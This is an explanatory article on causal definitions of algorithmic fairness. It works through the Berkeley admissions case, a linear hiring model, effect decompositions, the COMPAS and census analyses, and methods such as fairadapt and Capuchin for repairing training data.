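# Causal fairness: why finding an unfair path does not tell you how to remove it

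## Causal graphs and the main definitions of discrimination

Causal fairness is the study of discrimination in terms of cause and effect. Researchers trace how a decision is influenced by a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race or sex that should not unfairly affect it. A lender might use an applicant's race directly, but more often it uses something correlated with race, such as a postcode. People disagree about which of these influences are acceptable. The tools for tracing them come from causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with what would happen if something were changed, rather than with what occurs together. Since about 2017, computer scientists have applied these tools to the programs that help decide on loans, jobs and prison sentences.

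Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not prevent discrimination. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) gives the standard reason: an address often predicts race quite accurately, so a program that is not given race can still treat racial groups differently. A causal definition lets an analyst identify the particular path through which the protected attribute unfairly influences a decision, but it does not settle how to remove that influence. An employer who finds that a test puts women at an unfair disadvantage could rewrite the past records, retrain the model, adjust its scores, or change the conditions under which women prepare for the test. These remedies help different people and cost different amounts. The terms for describing unfair paths are usually taught through a fifty-year-old dispute about university admissions.

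### The Berkeley admissions case

In 1975 Bickel and colleagues published an analysis of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024), a monograph that sets out much of the field's theory, puts the difference at 14 percentage points. Such a difference between two groups' average outcomes is a group gap. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and among applicants to the same department, they did slightly better than men.

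A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables may directly influence which others. The graph for Berkeley admissions has arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex to admission. Department is a mediator, meaning that sex influences it and it influences admission. Sex can therefore affect admission directly, if an admissions officer prefers men, or indirectly, through the choice of department. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out a direct influence that the arrow would only have allowed for.

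The graph does not show how large each effect is. A structural causal model does, by adding the equations and random terms that produce each variable. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, the technical report that preceded the monograph, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) built such a model of Berkeley admissions with two kinds of department. A woman applies to a science department with probability 0.5 and a man with probability 0.7. Science departments admit 80% of applicants and arts and humanities departments admit 10%, regardless of sex. Overall, 45% of women and 59% of men get in, which reproduces the 14-point gap. The report then gives a rival model that a hostile team of analysts might bring to court, in which departments make no difference and the university admits 10% of women and 24% of men. This model also produces a 14-point gap, but under it the university is guilty of discrimination, while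 under the first it is innocent.

We can distinguish the two models by intervening on a variable, which means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. In Pearl's notation, do(department = science) sends every applicant to a science department. This closes the gap in the innocent model, where 80% of each sex then get in, but leaves men 14 points ahead in the guilty model.

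Unlike an intervention, which concerns a whole population, a counterfactual concerns one person. It keeps that person's random terms fixed, changes one fact, and recomputes the rest. The random terms in the innocent model stand for an applicant's leaning towards science and the impression left at interview. Each is a number between 0 and 1, with lower numbers counting in the applicant's favor. Women apply to science if the first number is below 0.5, men if it is below 0.7. Science departments admit anyone whose second number is below 0.8, while other departments admit only those below 0.1. A woman with the numbers 0.6 and 0.5 applies to arts and humanities and is rejected. Had she been a man with the same two numbers, she would have applied to science and been admitted. So she was rejected because of her sex, although no admissions officer considered it. Plečko and Bareinboim remark that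 society may be to blame here for the incentives it created while the university is not, which is a moral judgement that does not follow from the equations.

Berkeley's graph has no confounder, which is a variable that is associated with the protected attribute and influences the outcome but is not caused by the attribute. Courts in Broward County, Florida, use a program that predicts who will reoffend within two years, and it classed non-white people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. In those records, age differs between the racial groups and affects the prediction, but race does not cause age. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore treat age as a confounder and ask how much of the 9-point gap it explains.

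### A model small enough to work by hand

Three linear equations make the same ideas easier to calculate with:

X = 0 or 1, with equal chance

W = 2X + e

Y = X + W + u

The random terms e and u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X is the group a job applicant belongs to, W is the applicant's test score, and Y is later job performance. Group 0 averages 0 on both measures, and group 1 averages 2 on the test and 3 on job performance, so the gap in performance is 3. Raising X from 0 to 1 while holding the score fixed adds 1 to performance, which is the direct part of the gap. Raising X also raises the score by 2, and each point of score adds 1 to performance, so the indirect part is 2. There is no confounder, so these two parts account for the whole gap.

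Counterfactuals are just as easy to compute. For an applicant from group 0 who scored 1.4 and later performed at 2, the equations give e = 1.4 and u = 0.6. If X were 1 and e and u stayed the same, this person would score 3.4 and perform at 5.

In this model, if an employer hides X, the best linear prediction of performance from the score alone is 0.25 + 1.25W, and its average differs between the groups by 2.5. Of that difference, 2 comes from the score's actual influence on performance. The other 0.5 is half of the direct part, which remains because applicants with high scores are more likely to belong to group 1.

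### Splitting a gap into effects

Outside a simple linear model, "the direct part" needs a definition. Y(x) and W(x) are the outcome and score a person would have if X were set to x. Y(1, W(0)) is the outcome they would have if X were 1 but their score stayed at its value under X = 0. E is the average over the population. Pearl defined two effects in these terms in 2001.

Natural direct effect: E[Y(1, W(0))] − E[Y(0)]

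In plain terms, this is how much outcomes would change if people switched group but kept their old mediators.

Natural indirect effect: E[Y(0, W(1))] − E[Y(0)]

The indirect effect is how much outcomes would change if people stayed in their group but had the mediator values they would have had in the other group. In the hiring model, the two effects are 1 and 2.

Neither covers confounders. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, argued that an analysis of fairness must account for them, because practices such as redlining, where a bank refuses service to certain neighborhoods, can work through associations that race did not cause. They added a further quantity to cover these associations.

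Spurious effect: E[Y(0) | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0]

This is the difference that would remain between the two groups if everyone had attribute 0. In the hiring model it is zero because group membership is random.

Zhang and Bareinboim then proved that such effects, measured within one group, account for the whole gap whatever the form of the equations. The gap equals the spurious effect, plus the indirect effect of moving from 0 to 1, minus the direct effect of moving back from 1 to 0. A variant of the hiring model shows why one effect has to be measured in reverse. Let performance be Y = XW + u, so that the score raises performance only in group 1. The gap is now 2, but switching group while keeping the old score changes nothing on average, and neither does gaining the score without switching group. Both forward effects are therefore zero and cannot add up to the gap, which appears only when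 the group and the score change together.

Running one of the moves backwards makes the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but the split then depends on which move is reversed. If the direct effect runs forwards and the indirect effect backwards, the indirect path receives the full 2. If the directions are swapped, the direct path receives it. Both splits are arithmetically correct, but they would lead to opposite verdicts on an employer who is allowed to reward test scores but not to favor a group. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore propose averaging the two splits, which here assigns 1 to each path. The average is a sensible convention, but it does not establish who discriminated.

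### Definitions of discrimination

Causal effects measure influence but do not show whether that influence is unfair. To determine that, an analyst has to say which paths are allowed, meaning that people accept their influence as legitimate, for instance because the path runs through a skill the job requires. The main causal definitions of discrimination differ in how they incorporate this judgement. Below, R stands for a prediction or decision.

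In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) treat every path from the protected attribute as a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable, which is one that the attribute influences in a way people accept. Many people see department choice at Berkeley this way.

Unresolved discrimination: some directed path X → … → R contains no resolving variable.

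The attribute affects the decision through a path that nobody has justified. If there are no resolving variables, the definition forbids any causal influence of X on R.

Their other definition turns the burden of proof around and accepts every path except those through a proxy, an observable trait such as a name or a language spoken at home that goes with the attribute and should not count. With P for the proxy, a decision is free of the problem under this condition:

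No proxy discrimination: Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′

That is, setting the proxy to a different value would leave the distribution of decisions unchanged. Kilbertus and colleagues worked with proxies because it is hard to say what intervening on a person's race would mean, whereas anyone can change the name on an application.

Kusner and colleagues, also in 2017, proposed counterfactual fairness, which compares each person with an imagined version of the same person. In the notation used here it reads:

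Pr(R(x) = r | X = x, W = w) = Pr(R(x′) = r | X = x, W = w)

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction be the same as it would have been had their protected attribute been different. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out that the original wording of this definition permits two readings. The strict reading requires the equality to hold for every individual, while the looser one requires it to hold on average among people who share the same protected attribute and observed traits.

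These definitions can contradict each other even in the simple hiring model. Suppose people accept the test score W as a resolving variable, and the employer ranks applicants by W. The ranking shows no unresolved discrimination, because the only path from group to rank runs through the score. But it violates counterfactual fairness, because anyone in group 0 would have scored 2 points higher in group 1. Now suppose the employer ranks by W − 2X instead. This ranking satisfies counterfactual fairness, because W − 2X equals e, which would be the same for each applicant in either group. But it shows unresolved discrimination, because group membership now enters the ranking directly. An employer has to decide whether the score is a fair basis for ranking before either definition can be of use.

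Another weakness of counterfactual fairness is that it constrains only the total effect of the attribute, which can be zero when two large effects cancel. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with a start-up where women perform better than men by one unit, but the executive who sets salaries has an unconscious bias and pays men one unit more for the same performance. The two effects cancel exactly, so every woman earns what she would have earned as a man. The criterion therefore holds for everyone, even though the women are underpaid for their work.

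Path-specific fairness avoids this by judging paths one at a time. Nabi and Shpitser, in 2018, defined discrimination as a path-specific effect, the change in an outcome when the attribute changes along chosen paths only:

E[Y(X = 1 along the unfair paths, X = 0 along all others)] − E[Y(0)]

They asked that this effect stay within a narrow range around zero. In 2019, Chiappa applied the idea to individuals, defining a decision as fair to a person if it matches the one that person would have received had the attribute differed along the unfair paths alone. If the direct path is the only unfair one in the hiring model, the path-specific effect equals the natural direct effect, which is 1. The definition is most useful when there are several mediators, because an analyst can treat the path through marital status as unfair and the one through education as fair. Kilbertus and colleagues considered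 judging every path separately but called it tedious in practice, so they sorted variables instead.

### Why statistics alone cannot replace the graph

Most fairness criteria in machine learning do not involve causes. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute, and equalized odds requires this independence among people with the same true outcome. These criteria have the advantage that anyone can check them from a table of data without assuming a causal graph.

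A test of demographic parity fails when influences offset each other. Plečko and Bareinboim construct a hiring process in which women do better on a test than men of the same age, older candidates do better than younger ones, and women in the applicant pool are younger because they tend to leave the profession earlier. Men and women end up with equal average scores and equal hiring rates. The zero gap combines an indirect effect of 14 points with a spurious effect that fully offsets it. An employer might let this stand if the women moved to other careers by choice. The test gives the same result if something drove them out, in which case the equal rates conceal a wrong.

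Richer data would distinguish the two Berkeley models, because admission rates differ by department in the innocent model and not in the guilty one. But Kilbertus and colleagues proved that richer data is not enough in general. Their Theorem 1 supposes that an analyst knows the full joint distribution of attribute, features and true outcome, and has decided which variables are resolving. Even then, no criterion computed from that distribution can in general determine whether the most accurate possible predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. The same holds for the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds. The proof uses two graphs from earlier work by Hardt, Price and Srebro. Both can generate identical data, but the best predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination in only one of them.

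Kilbertus and colleagues state a caveat to their theorem. Their two graphs would ordinarily produce different patterns of independence in the data, so the data can match only if some influences cancel exactly. Statisticians often rule out such coincidences by assuming "faithfulness", and under established conditions of that kind an analyst can sometimes detect unresolved discrimination from data. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that people who design predictors tune them to produce exact cancellation, so it is not a coincidence here.

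The hiring model has a twin that needs no cancellation at all. Assume that e and u follow the normal distribution, and consider a different set of equations:

Y = 3X + v, where v has variance 2

W = X/2 + Y/2 + r, where r has variance 1/2

If v and r are also normal, and independent of each other, these equations generate exactly the same joint distribution of X, W and Y as the original ones. But W now comes after Y, so it could be a rating that a supervisor writes after watching the person work, rather than an entrance test. Nothing mediates the effect of group on performance in this model, so the direct effect is 3 and the indirect effect is 0, whereas in the original model they were 1 and 2. No amount of data on these variables could distinguish the two models. Asking the personnel office when the score was recorded would settle the question, and causal definitions depend on this kind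 of knowledge.

### A pay gap taken apart

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the decomposition to 2018 US census data on government employees, among whom men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. They treat age, race and nationality as confounders. The mediators are marital and family status, education, and details of the work. *Census Dataset Analysis*, a documentation page for their decomposition software, repeats the analysis on 20,000 of the records. The table gives each part's contribution to men's higher earnings, in dollars a year, with 95% confidence intervals.

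| Part of the gap | Plečko and Bareinboim | *Census Dataset Analysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9,980 ± 1,049 | 10,891 ± 443 |
| Indirect | 5,126 ± 778 | 5,190 ± 342 |
| Spurious | −1,675 ± 955 | −1,027 ± 435 |
| Sum of the parts | 13,431 | 15,054 |
| Reported gap | about 14,000 | 15,054 |

The sign of the spurious part needs care because the technical report and the software page label the groups differently. The technical report labels women as group 0 and men as group 1, and its formula subtracts the spurious effect. Subtracting −1,675 would bring the total to $16,781, well above the gap it is meant to explain. The software page's code labels men as group 0, and there the parts add up to the gap exactly, to the dollar. With those labels, the confounders slightly favor women, who would earn about $1,000 more than men if the two groups differed only in age, race and the other background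 traits. The same labels bring the technical report's parts to $13,431, reasonably close to its rounded gap.

By the software page's figures, roughly 72% of the gap is direct and 34% is indirect, while the confounders offset about 7%. Plečko and Bareinboim regard the direct part as evidence that women are treated worse because they are women. It is evidence, but "direct" here means only that the influence bypasses every mediator in the data. The data omit years of experience, for example, so if sex affects experience and experience affects pay, that influence counts as direct. The indirect part combines the paths through hours worked, occupation, schooling, marriage and number of children, and few people would consider all of those paths fair or all of them unfair.

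## What a causal definition leaves undecided

Even if everyone agreed that the direct part of the pay gap was unfair and that the part running through hours worked was fair, the government would still not know how to set anyone's salary. A causal definition of discrimination constrains how decisions may depend on the protected attribute, but usually many decision rules satisfy it, and some of them are absurd. In the hiring model, if people accept the test score as a resolving variable, any ranking based only on the score is free of unresolved discrimination, including one that puts the lowest scorers first.

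In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) write that causal definitions in general "do not yield a unique policy". They give the example of a college that has room for a fraction b of its applicants and admits each one with probability b. Changing an applicant's race would not change their chance of admission, so this lottery satisfies both counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness.

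The lottery also satisfies two definitions that sort applicants by what admission would do for them. Counterfactual equalized odds requires the college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not. Conditional principal fairness requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who share certain chosen traits and would have the same outcomes as one another, both if admitted and if rejected. Of the definitions that Nilforoshan and colleagues consider, the lottery can fail only counterfactual predictive parity, which requires rejected applicants from each group to have been equally likely to graduate if admitted. A lottery rejects a random sample of each group, so it meets this condition only if the groups as a whole would have graduated at the same rate.

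To get from a definition to a single rule, researchers add a goal and pick the rule that serves it best. Nabi and Shpitser, like Chiappa, looked for the rule that agrees most closely with recorded outcomes. Others stayed close to an existing policy. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) proposes changing a data set so that its unfair effects fall below a threshold, while keeping its joint distribution as close as possible to the original. Nilforoshan and colleagues wanted to know what is lost by satisfying the definitions, so they maximized an applicant's chance of graduating plus a fixed bonus for members of one group. The size of the bonus represents how much the college values diversity.

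These goals are not neutral. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) point out in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* that staying close to a recorded outcome is undesirable if discrimination helped to produce that outcome. Two analysts who choose different goals can therefore recommend different people for the same job, even if they share a causal graph and a definition of discrimination.

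### Five predictors for one job

The small hiring model shows how much the recommendations can differ. In that model, members of group 1 score 2 points higher on the test on average, each point adds 1 to job performance, and belonging to group 1 directly adds another 1. The table below compares five ways to predict performance. Each includes a constant that makes its average prediction equal to average performance, which is 1.5. "Error" is the average squared difference between predicted and actual performance. The last two columns give the predictions for applicant A, who belongs to group 0 and scored 1, and applicant B, who belongs to group 1 and scored 2.

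| Predictor | Formula | Error | Group gap | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | X + W | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Refitted | 0.25 + 1.25W | 1.125 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| Trimmed | 0.5 + W | 1.25 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Adjusted | 1.5 + W − 2X | 3.25 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Constant | 1.5 | 4.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

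The full predictor is as accurate as any predictor can be. Its error of 1 comes entirely from the random term u, which nothing in the data predicts. The predictor also reproduces both effects of group on actual performance.

If an employer deletes group membership from the data and refits the predictor, the score gets extra weight because it stands in for the missing attribute. *On the Direction of Discrimination* (2018) describes this as an artifact of minimizing error, which can arise when the missing attribute helps prediction and a program can approximately infer it from other variables.

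Deleting further variables can increase discrimination. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) reports a simulation in which the outcome depended mainly on whether two traits matched, which they did for 75% of one group and 80% of the other. Measured discrimination was 14.0% for a model trained on both traits. Removing one trait and retraining the model raised it to 24.8%. The two traits together acted as a proxy for group membership, and removing one left the other in place.

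The trimmed predictor avoids the extra weight on the score. The employer fits the model with group membership included, then drops the group term and keeps the score's coefficient at 1. The employer needs to record group membership in the training data, but not at the time of hiring. An auditor who checks only for a direct effect will pass both the refitted and trimmed predictors. Only the refitted predictor lets the score stand in for group membership when that improves accuracy, as it does here by 0.125.

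The adjusted predictor is counterfactually fair because, if A had belonged to group 1, A would have scored 3 and still received a prediction of 2.5. But group membership still affects the prediction along both paths, and the direct effect of −2 cancels the indirect effect of +2.

The cancellation reverses the ranking of the two applicants. The trimmed predictor gives A 1.5 and B 2.5, while the adjusted predictor gives A 2.5 and B 1.5. Whether that is a defect depends on what caused the two-point difference between the groups. If the cause was schooling that was out of reach for group 0, it seems reasonable to compare applicants with their own group, and A scored a point above the group 0 average while B only matched the group 1 average. But in this model a higher score does raise performance, and applicants like B will outperform applicants like A by 2 points on average. The same arithmetic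 applies to the underpaid women at the start-up.

Among predictors that are linear in X and W, only a constant predictor removes both effects without relying on cancellation. It gives every applicant the same score, so it can't be used to choose between them.

### How to subtract a proxy

Cancellation can also be the aim of a repair. Kilbertus and colleagues give a procedure for removing proxy discrimination that works by setting one path against another. Suppose that P measures how much of the majority language an applicant speaks at home, and that F is the applicant's mark on a written test. Group membership affects both, and the language spoken at home affects the mark:

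P = X + n

F = X + 2P + m

The terms n and m are random, with mean 0 and variance 1. The employer wants a predictor of the form R = λP + μF and has decided that P should have no influence on it. Leaving P out is not enough, because P would still influence R through F. Omitting the proxy works only if it affects none of the remaining features.

Kilbertus and colleagues begin by intervening on the proxy, replacing its equation with a fixed value p. The mark becomes F = X + 2p + m. They then substitute this into the predictor, so that every term is either p or something p does not affect:

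R = (λ + 2μ)p + μ(X + m)

The predictor is free of proxy discrimination if its distribution is the same for every p, which requires λ = −2μ. That leaves one free number, μ, to fit to the training data, and the predictor is

R = μ(F − 2P)

The employer subtracts the home language's contribution from the written mark and can use the rest for prediction. Some influence of group membership remains, because F − 2P equals X + m, which still averages one point higher in group 1. The procedure permits this because that influence does not run through the proxy.

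The number 2 has to be the causal effect of P on F. Group membership raises both variables, so an ordinary regression of F on P gives a slope of 2.2 instead. An employer who subtracted 2.2P would overcorrect, and each additional unit of P would lower an applicant's prediction by 0.2μ. Regression gives the right number if group membership directly affects only one of the two variables. Otherwise the employer needs another way to estimate the effect, which Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge is hard. They worked out the procedure for linear equations and did not try it on real data.

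### When the model cannot use the attribute

The procedure runs into trouble when the aim is to remove unresolved discrimination. Suppose the test score W is a resolving variable, so that its influence is acceptable, and the employer also has an interviewer's rating:

V = X + W + t

The rating reflects the score and t, something the interviewer noticed that the test missed, and adds a point for anyone in group 1. The employer wants to remove that point and keep everything else, using a predictor of the form R = λW + μV.

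Kilbertus and colleagues again begin with an intervention. They replace W with a random draw η from its overall distribution, which interrupts every path through the score. The predictor becomes

R = (λ + μ)η + μX + μt

The predictor's distribution must not change with X, and the obvious way to ensure that is to set μ to 0, which discards the rating. The employer then loses the interviewer's independent observation. This also removes the path from group to score to rating from the predictor, even though that path passes through a variable everyone had accepted.

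In the language example, the model had the proxy as an input and could subtract its influence. The interviewer's extra point comes from group membership itself, and a model without access to group membership has nothing to subtract. If it has access, the repair is easy:

R = λW + μ(V − X)

Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that a model without the protected attribute as an input cannot in general be adjusted for unresolved discrimination without also removing accepted influences. It can be possible by chance. If a second interviewer took a point away from group 1, for example, adding the two ratings would cancel both biases. But there is no general method for finding such combinations, and an employer has no reason to expect that a suitable combination exists.

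A model that does not use the attribute can avoid a direct effect, but it often cannot separate the fair and unfair parts of a variable such as the rating. A fair model may therefore need to use the attribute. This more precise repair may be unavailable where the law forbids using group membership in individual decisions.

### A zero gap with effects inside it

Many machine learning methods pursue a simpler target, equal average predictions in the two groups, without using a causal graph. Plečko and Bareinboim proved that in linear models, meeting this target almost never removes the causal effects, a result they call the Fair Prediction Theorem.

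The hiring model shows why. Every linear predictor has the form c + aX + bW, so choosing one means choosing the weights a and b. The direct effect is a, the indirect effect is 2b, and the group gap is a + 2b. With the best choice of c, the error is

1 + (1 − b)² + (3 − a − 2b)²/4

If the employer requires a zero gap, a + 2b must equal 0, and the last term is 9/4 for any weights that satisfy this. The error is then lowest when b = 1 and a = −2, which are the weights of the adjusted predictor. A program that minimizes error with no group gap will therefore find the solution in which two effects of size 2 cancel.

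Other numbers give the same kind of solution. If group membership changes the score by g, and each point of score changes performance by k, then the best predictor with a zero gap has an indirect effect of gk and a direct effect of −gk. Both effects are zero only if group membership does not affect the score (g = 0) or the score does not affect performance (k = 0).

The theorem extends this to any number of mediators and confounders. Plečko and Bareinboim consider linear models whose coefficients are drawn at random between −1 and 1. For each model, they take the linear predictor with the smallest squared error among those with a zero gap. The probability that this predictor also has zero direct, indirect and spurious effects is zero.

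Their lecture slides on the theorem illustrate the proof geometrically. Each predictor is a point in space whose coordinates are its weights. Predictors with equal error lie on an ellipsoid around the true weights. Predictors that satisfy the zero-gap condition lie on a flat surface through the origin. In the simplest case, only the predictor at the origin has no direct, indirect or spurious effect. An ellipsoid growing outwards from the true weights would first touch the surface at the origin only by coincidence.

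Effects that are almost never zero could still usually be negligible, so Plečko and Bareinboim added a second part to the theorem. For any given number of mediators and confounders, there is some positive threshold such that at most a quarter of the random models keep all three effects within it. The theorem does not specify the threshold's size. With one mediator and no confounder, it is about 0.07 in a setting where no effect can exceed 1, so many of the remaining effects are small. Real coefficients are also not random draws, and an analyst may have good grounds for believing that one of them is zero. But the theorem does show that a zero gap doesn't guarantee that all three effects are negligible.

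Plečko and Bareinboim conjecture that the problem extends to more complex models, though they say formal results are difficult to obtain. As evidence they offer a test on records from COMPAS, the risk-scoring program used in Broward County. They trained an unconstrained classifier to predict reoffending as a baseline, and then applied three well-known methods for closing a group gap:

- Reweighing changes how much each training record counts, so that race and reoffending are unrelated in the weighted data. They trained a logistic regression on the result.
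- Reductions build a limit on the gap into the training of the model, which was also a logistic regression.
- Reject-option classification leaves a trained model alone and gives each racial group its own cutoff for a "high-risk" label, keeping the cutoffs as close to 0.5 as possible. They applied it to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

All three methods substantially shrank the racial gap in predictions, as their designers intended, but none brought the direct, indirect and spurious effects all to zero. A court that adopted one of these models could report nearly equal rates while race still influenced the predictions along particular paths. The comparison used one data set and one version of each method, so it illustrates the conjecture but does not show how often the problem occurs.

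### The choices behind a repair

A causal definition and a data set leave several decisions to whoever carries out the repair. The graph does not determine, for example, which paths to act on. Tang and colleagues describe a chain in which a basketball player's sex affects their height, which affects their position on court. They contrast it with a chain from nationality to favorite color to reckless driving. The two graphs are identical, but the first chain may be morally neutral and the second objectionable. In the hiring model, an employer who objects only to the direct path can use the trimmed predictor. An employer who also objects to the path through the score can use only the adjusted predictor or the constant.

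Removing an effect also requires a baseline, because "no effect of group" can mean treating everyone as a member of group 0 or treating everyone as a member of group 1. If the employer removes the direct effect by setting X to 0 for everyone, the prediction is W, and if the employer sets X to 1, it is W + 1. Applicants keep the same order either way, but the choice of baseline can change who qualifies. If the job requires a predicted performance of 2, only B qualifies when X is set to 0, but A also qualifies when X is set to 1. The trimmed predictor adds 0.5 to W, halfway between the two baselines, and has an error of 1.25, compared with 1.5 for either baseline.

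The baseline matters more when effects interact. In the variant where performance is Y = XW + u, a higher score improves performance only for members of group 1. The employer can remove the direct effect by setting X to either 0 or 1 for everyone. Setting it to 0 predicts the same performance for all applicants, while setting it to 1 ranks them by their scores.

People also disagree about whether effects may cancel. Kilbertus and colleagues cancel paths on purpose, and counterfactual fairness allows any cancellation that leaves each person's prediction unchanged. Plečko and Bareinboim require each unfair effect to be zero separately. Their standard detects the underpayment of women at the start-up. But if it is applied to both paths in the hiring model, it also excludes the adjusted predictor, which some people would regard as a sensible correction for unequal schooling. The only linear predictor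 that meets the standard is then the constant.

A definition that permits influence along a path does not usually specify how much. The refitted predictor, for example, increases the permitted effect of the score from 2 to 2.5, which the definition of unresolved discrimination does not forbid. Plečko and Bareinboim propose in their slides that an allowed effect in the prediction should equal the corresponding effect in the real outcome. In the hiring model, the trimmed predictor is then the only linear one with the required direct effect of 0 and indirect effect of 2, apart from the choice of constant.

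*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) tests the requirement on the COMPAS data. In its example, a court allows the spurious effect of race, which runs through confounders such as age, but forbids the direct and indirect effects. The test compares the spurious effect in predictions with the one in actual reoffending. It found no significant difference for the commercial program's predictions (p = 0.30) or for a repaired version (p = 0.32). These results are consistent with the effects being equal but do not prove it. The requirement also makes the recorded outcome the standard for every allowed path, so it depends on the quality of the record.

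Finally, a causal definition leaves open whether to change the data, the training or the predictions. An employer can get the adjusted predictor in three ways. It can subtract 2 from the recorded scores of group 1 and train on the altered data, train on the original data under a zero-gap constraint, or take the full predictor and subtract 3 from its output for everyone in group 1. If the employer then sets the average to 1.5, all three methods give every applicant the same prediction. This agreement depends on the model being simple.

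None of the three routes changes how anyone performs at work, so the performance gap remains 3. If a training scheme instead raised everyone in group 0 by 2 points on the skill the test measures, their performance would also rise by 2 and the gap would fall to 1. Tang and colleagues caution that decision-makers often cannot control the process that generates the data. An employer can edit a spreadsheet, for example, but may have no say over the schools its applicants attended.

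## Rewriting the training data

An employer can edit the spreadsheet, and several repairs work this way. The employer alters past records so that they look as if the unfair paths had never existed, then trains a model on them in the usual way. Computer scientists call this pre-processing. It works with any training method, and the employer can train many models on the same altered data.

In the hiring model, an employer who regards both paths as unfair subtracts 2 from the recorded score of everyone in group 1 and 3 from their recorded performance. Each person's score is then e and their performance is e + u, regardless of group, so a program trained on these records has no group difference to learn. Real data don't come with equations, so practical methods have to estimate what to change, and they differ in which part of the record they change.

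### Changing the decisions

*A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination*, by Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu, changes how decisions depend on people's traits but not the traits themselves. The user supplies a data set, a protected attribute, a threshold and a list of "redlining attributes", whose influence on the decision nobody can justify. If a lender's list includes postcode but not income, influence that runs from race through postcode to the loan decision counts as indirect discrimination, while influence through income is acceptable.

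The first algorithm measures the discrimination. It learns a causal graph from the data, with part of the causal order fixed in advance (for instance, sex before education and education before income). It then computes the path-specific effects along the direct arrow and the paths through redlining attributes. The three researchers count an effect above 5 percentage points as discrimination, a threshold they take from British legislation of 1975.

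A second algorithm removes the unfair effects that the first one finds. Each combination of traits has a probability of a favorable decision. For example, white applicants with a high income in a certain postcode might have a 70% chance of getting a loan. The algorithm searches for new probabilities that bring both effects within the threshold while minimizing the sum of squared changes to the joint distribution. It then generates a new data set from them.

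The researchers tested this on the Adult data, US census records used in many fairness studies. Being male raised the chance of a high income by 2.5 percentage points directly and by 17.5 points through marital status, and the repair reduced these effects to 1.3 and 4.9 points. In the Dutch census of 2001, the repair reduced a direct effect of sex on occupation from 22 points to 5. Both large effects ended almost exactly at the 5-point threshold because the algorithm changes the data only as much as it must, so a user who sets a threshold should expect nearly that much discrimination to remain.

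Part of the marital-status effect may come from a flaw in the data. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Interventional Fairness*, point out that the Adult records give household income for married people, and that most of the married people in them are men. Some of the apparent income advantage of married men could therefore be their wives' earnings.

### Adding and deleting records

Salimi and colleagues treat fairness as a problem of database repair, which means finding a small set of insertions and deletions that makes a table obey a rule. The user lists the allowed variables, also called resolving variables, but does not have to supply a causal graph. The rule is that among people with the same values of the allowed variables, the outcome must be independent of everything else, including the protected attribute.

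In one of their worked examples, with concrete labels added, seven people apply to the same department. It admits three of the five women and both men. The repair deletes one admitted woman and one admitted man and adds a fictional rejected man, which leaves half of each sex admitted. Deleting the two rejected women instead would also satisfy the rule, with only two changes, but the records would then show a department that rejects no one.

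Finding the smallest repair is computationally hard, so the Capuchin system offers several approximations. One uses a logic solver to satisfy the rule while adding or removing as few records as it can. Another, independent coupling, keeps each department's total admissions and its numbers of male and female applicants, but recalculates how many of each sex were admitted as if sex and admission were unrelated. If a department admits 16 of 20 men and 16 of 80 women, this method gives both sexes the department's overall admission rate of 32%.

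The guarantee covers any classifier whose predicted probabilities stay close to the frequencies in the repaired data. Changing the protected attribute while holding the allowed variables fixed by intervention would not change such a classifier's rate of favorable predictions. This protects groups but not each individual. Salimi and colleagues give the example of a college where an unobserved coin toss decides whether men or women get in. Both sexes have the same chance of admission, but every applicant would have had the opposite result if they had been the other sex.

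Working without a graph also has a drawback, because any variable missing from the user's list loses its influence on the outcome. For example, Salimi and colleagues' definition counts a college as fair if both departments admit purely on qualifications and sex affects only which department people choose. But if the user lists department as the only allowed variable, the repair will break the link between qualifications and admission. On the Adult data, where Salimi and colleagues allowed education, occupation, age and hours worked, a loose version of the repair removed almost half of the measured discrimination and lowered accuracy by only 1%.

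### Moving people to another group's distribution

A third approach keeps every person in the data and rewrites their traits as well as their outcomes. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) describes a program, fairadapt, that does this. The user supplies a causal graph, a list of resolving variables and a baseline group. Fairadapt leaves the resolving variables unchanged and rewrites the other variables that the protected attribute influences, causes before effects.

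In the fairadapt example, a lender's graph runs from sex to education to salary to loan repayment, with men as the baseline. If a woman has more education than 60% of women, fairadapt assigns her the level that exceeds that of 60% of men. If she earns more than 70% of women with her original education, it then assigns her a salary higher than that of 70% of men with her new level of education. It adapts her loan repayment last, in the same way. The program estimates these distributions with quantile regression forests, which predict the whole spread of a variable instead of only its average.

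In the hiring model, with group 0 as the baseline, fairadapt gives the same result as the subtraction. For someone in group 1 with a score of 3.5 and a performance of 4, it changes the score to 1.5 and the performance to 1.

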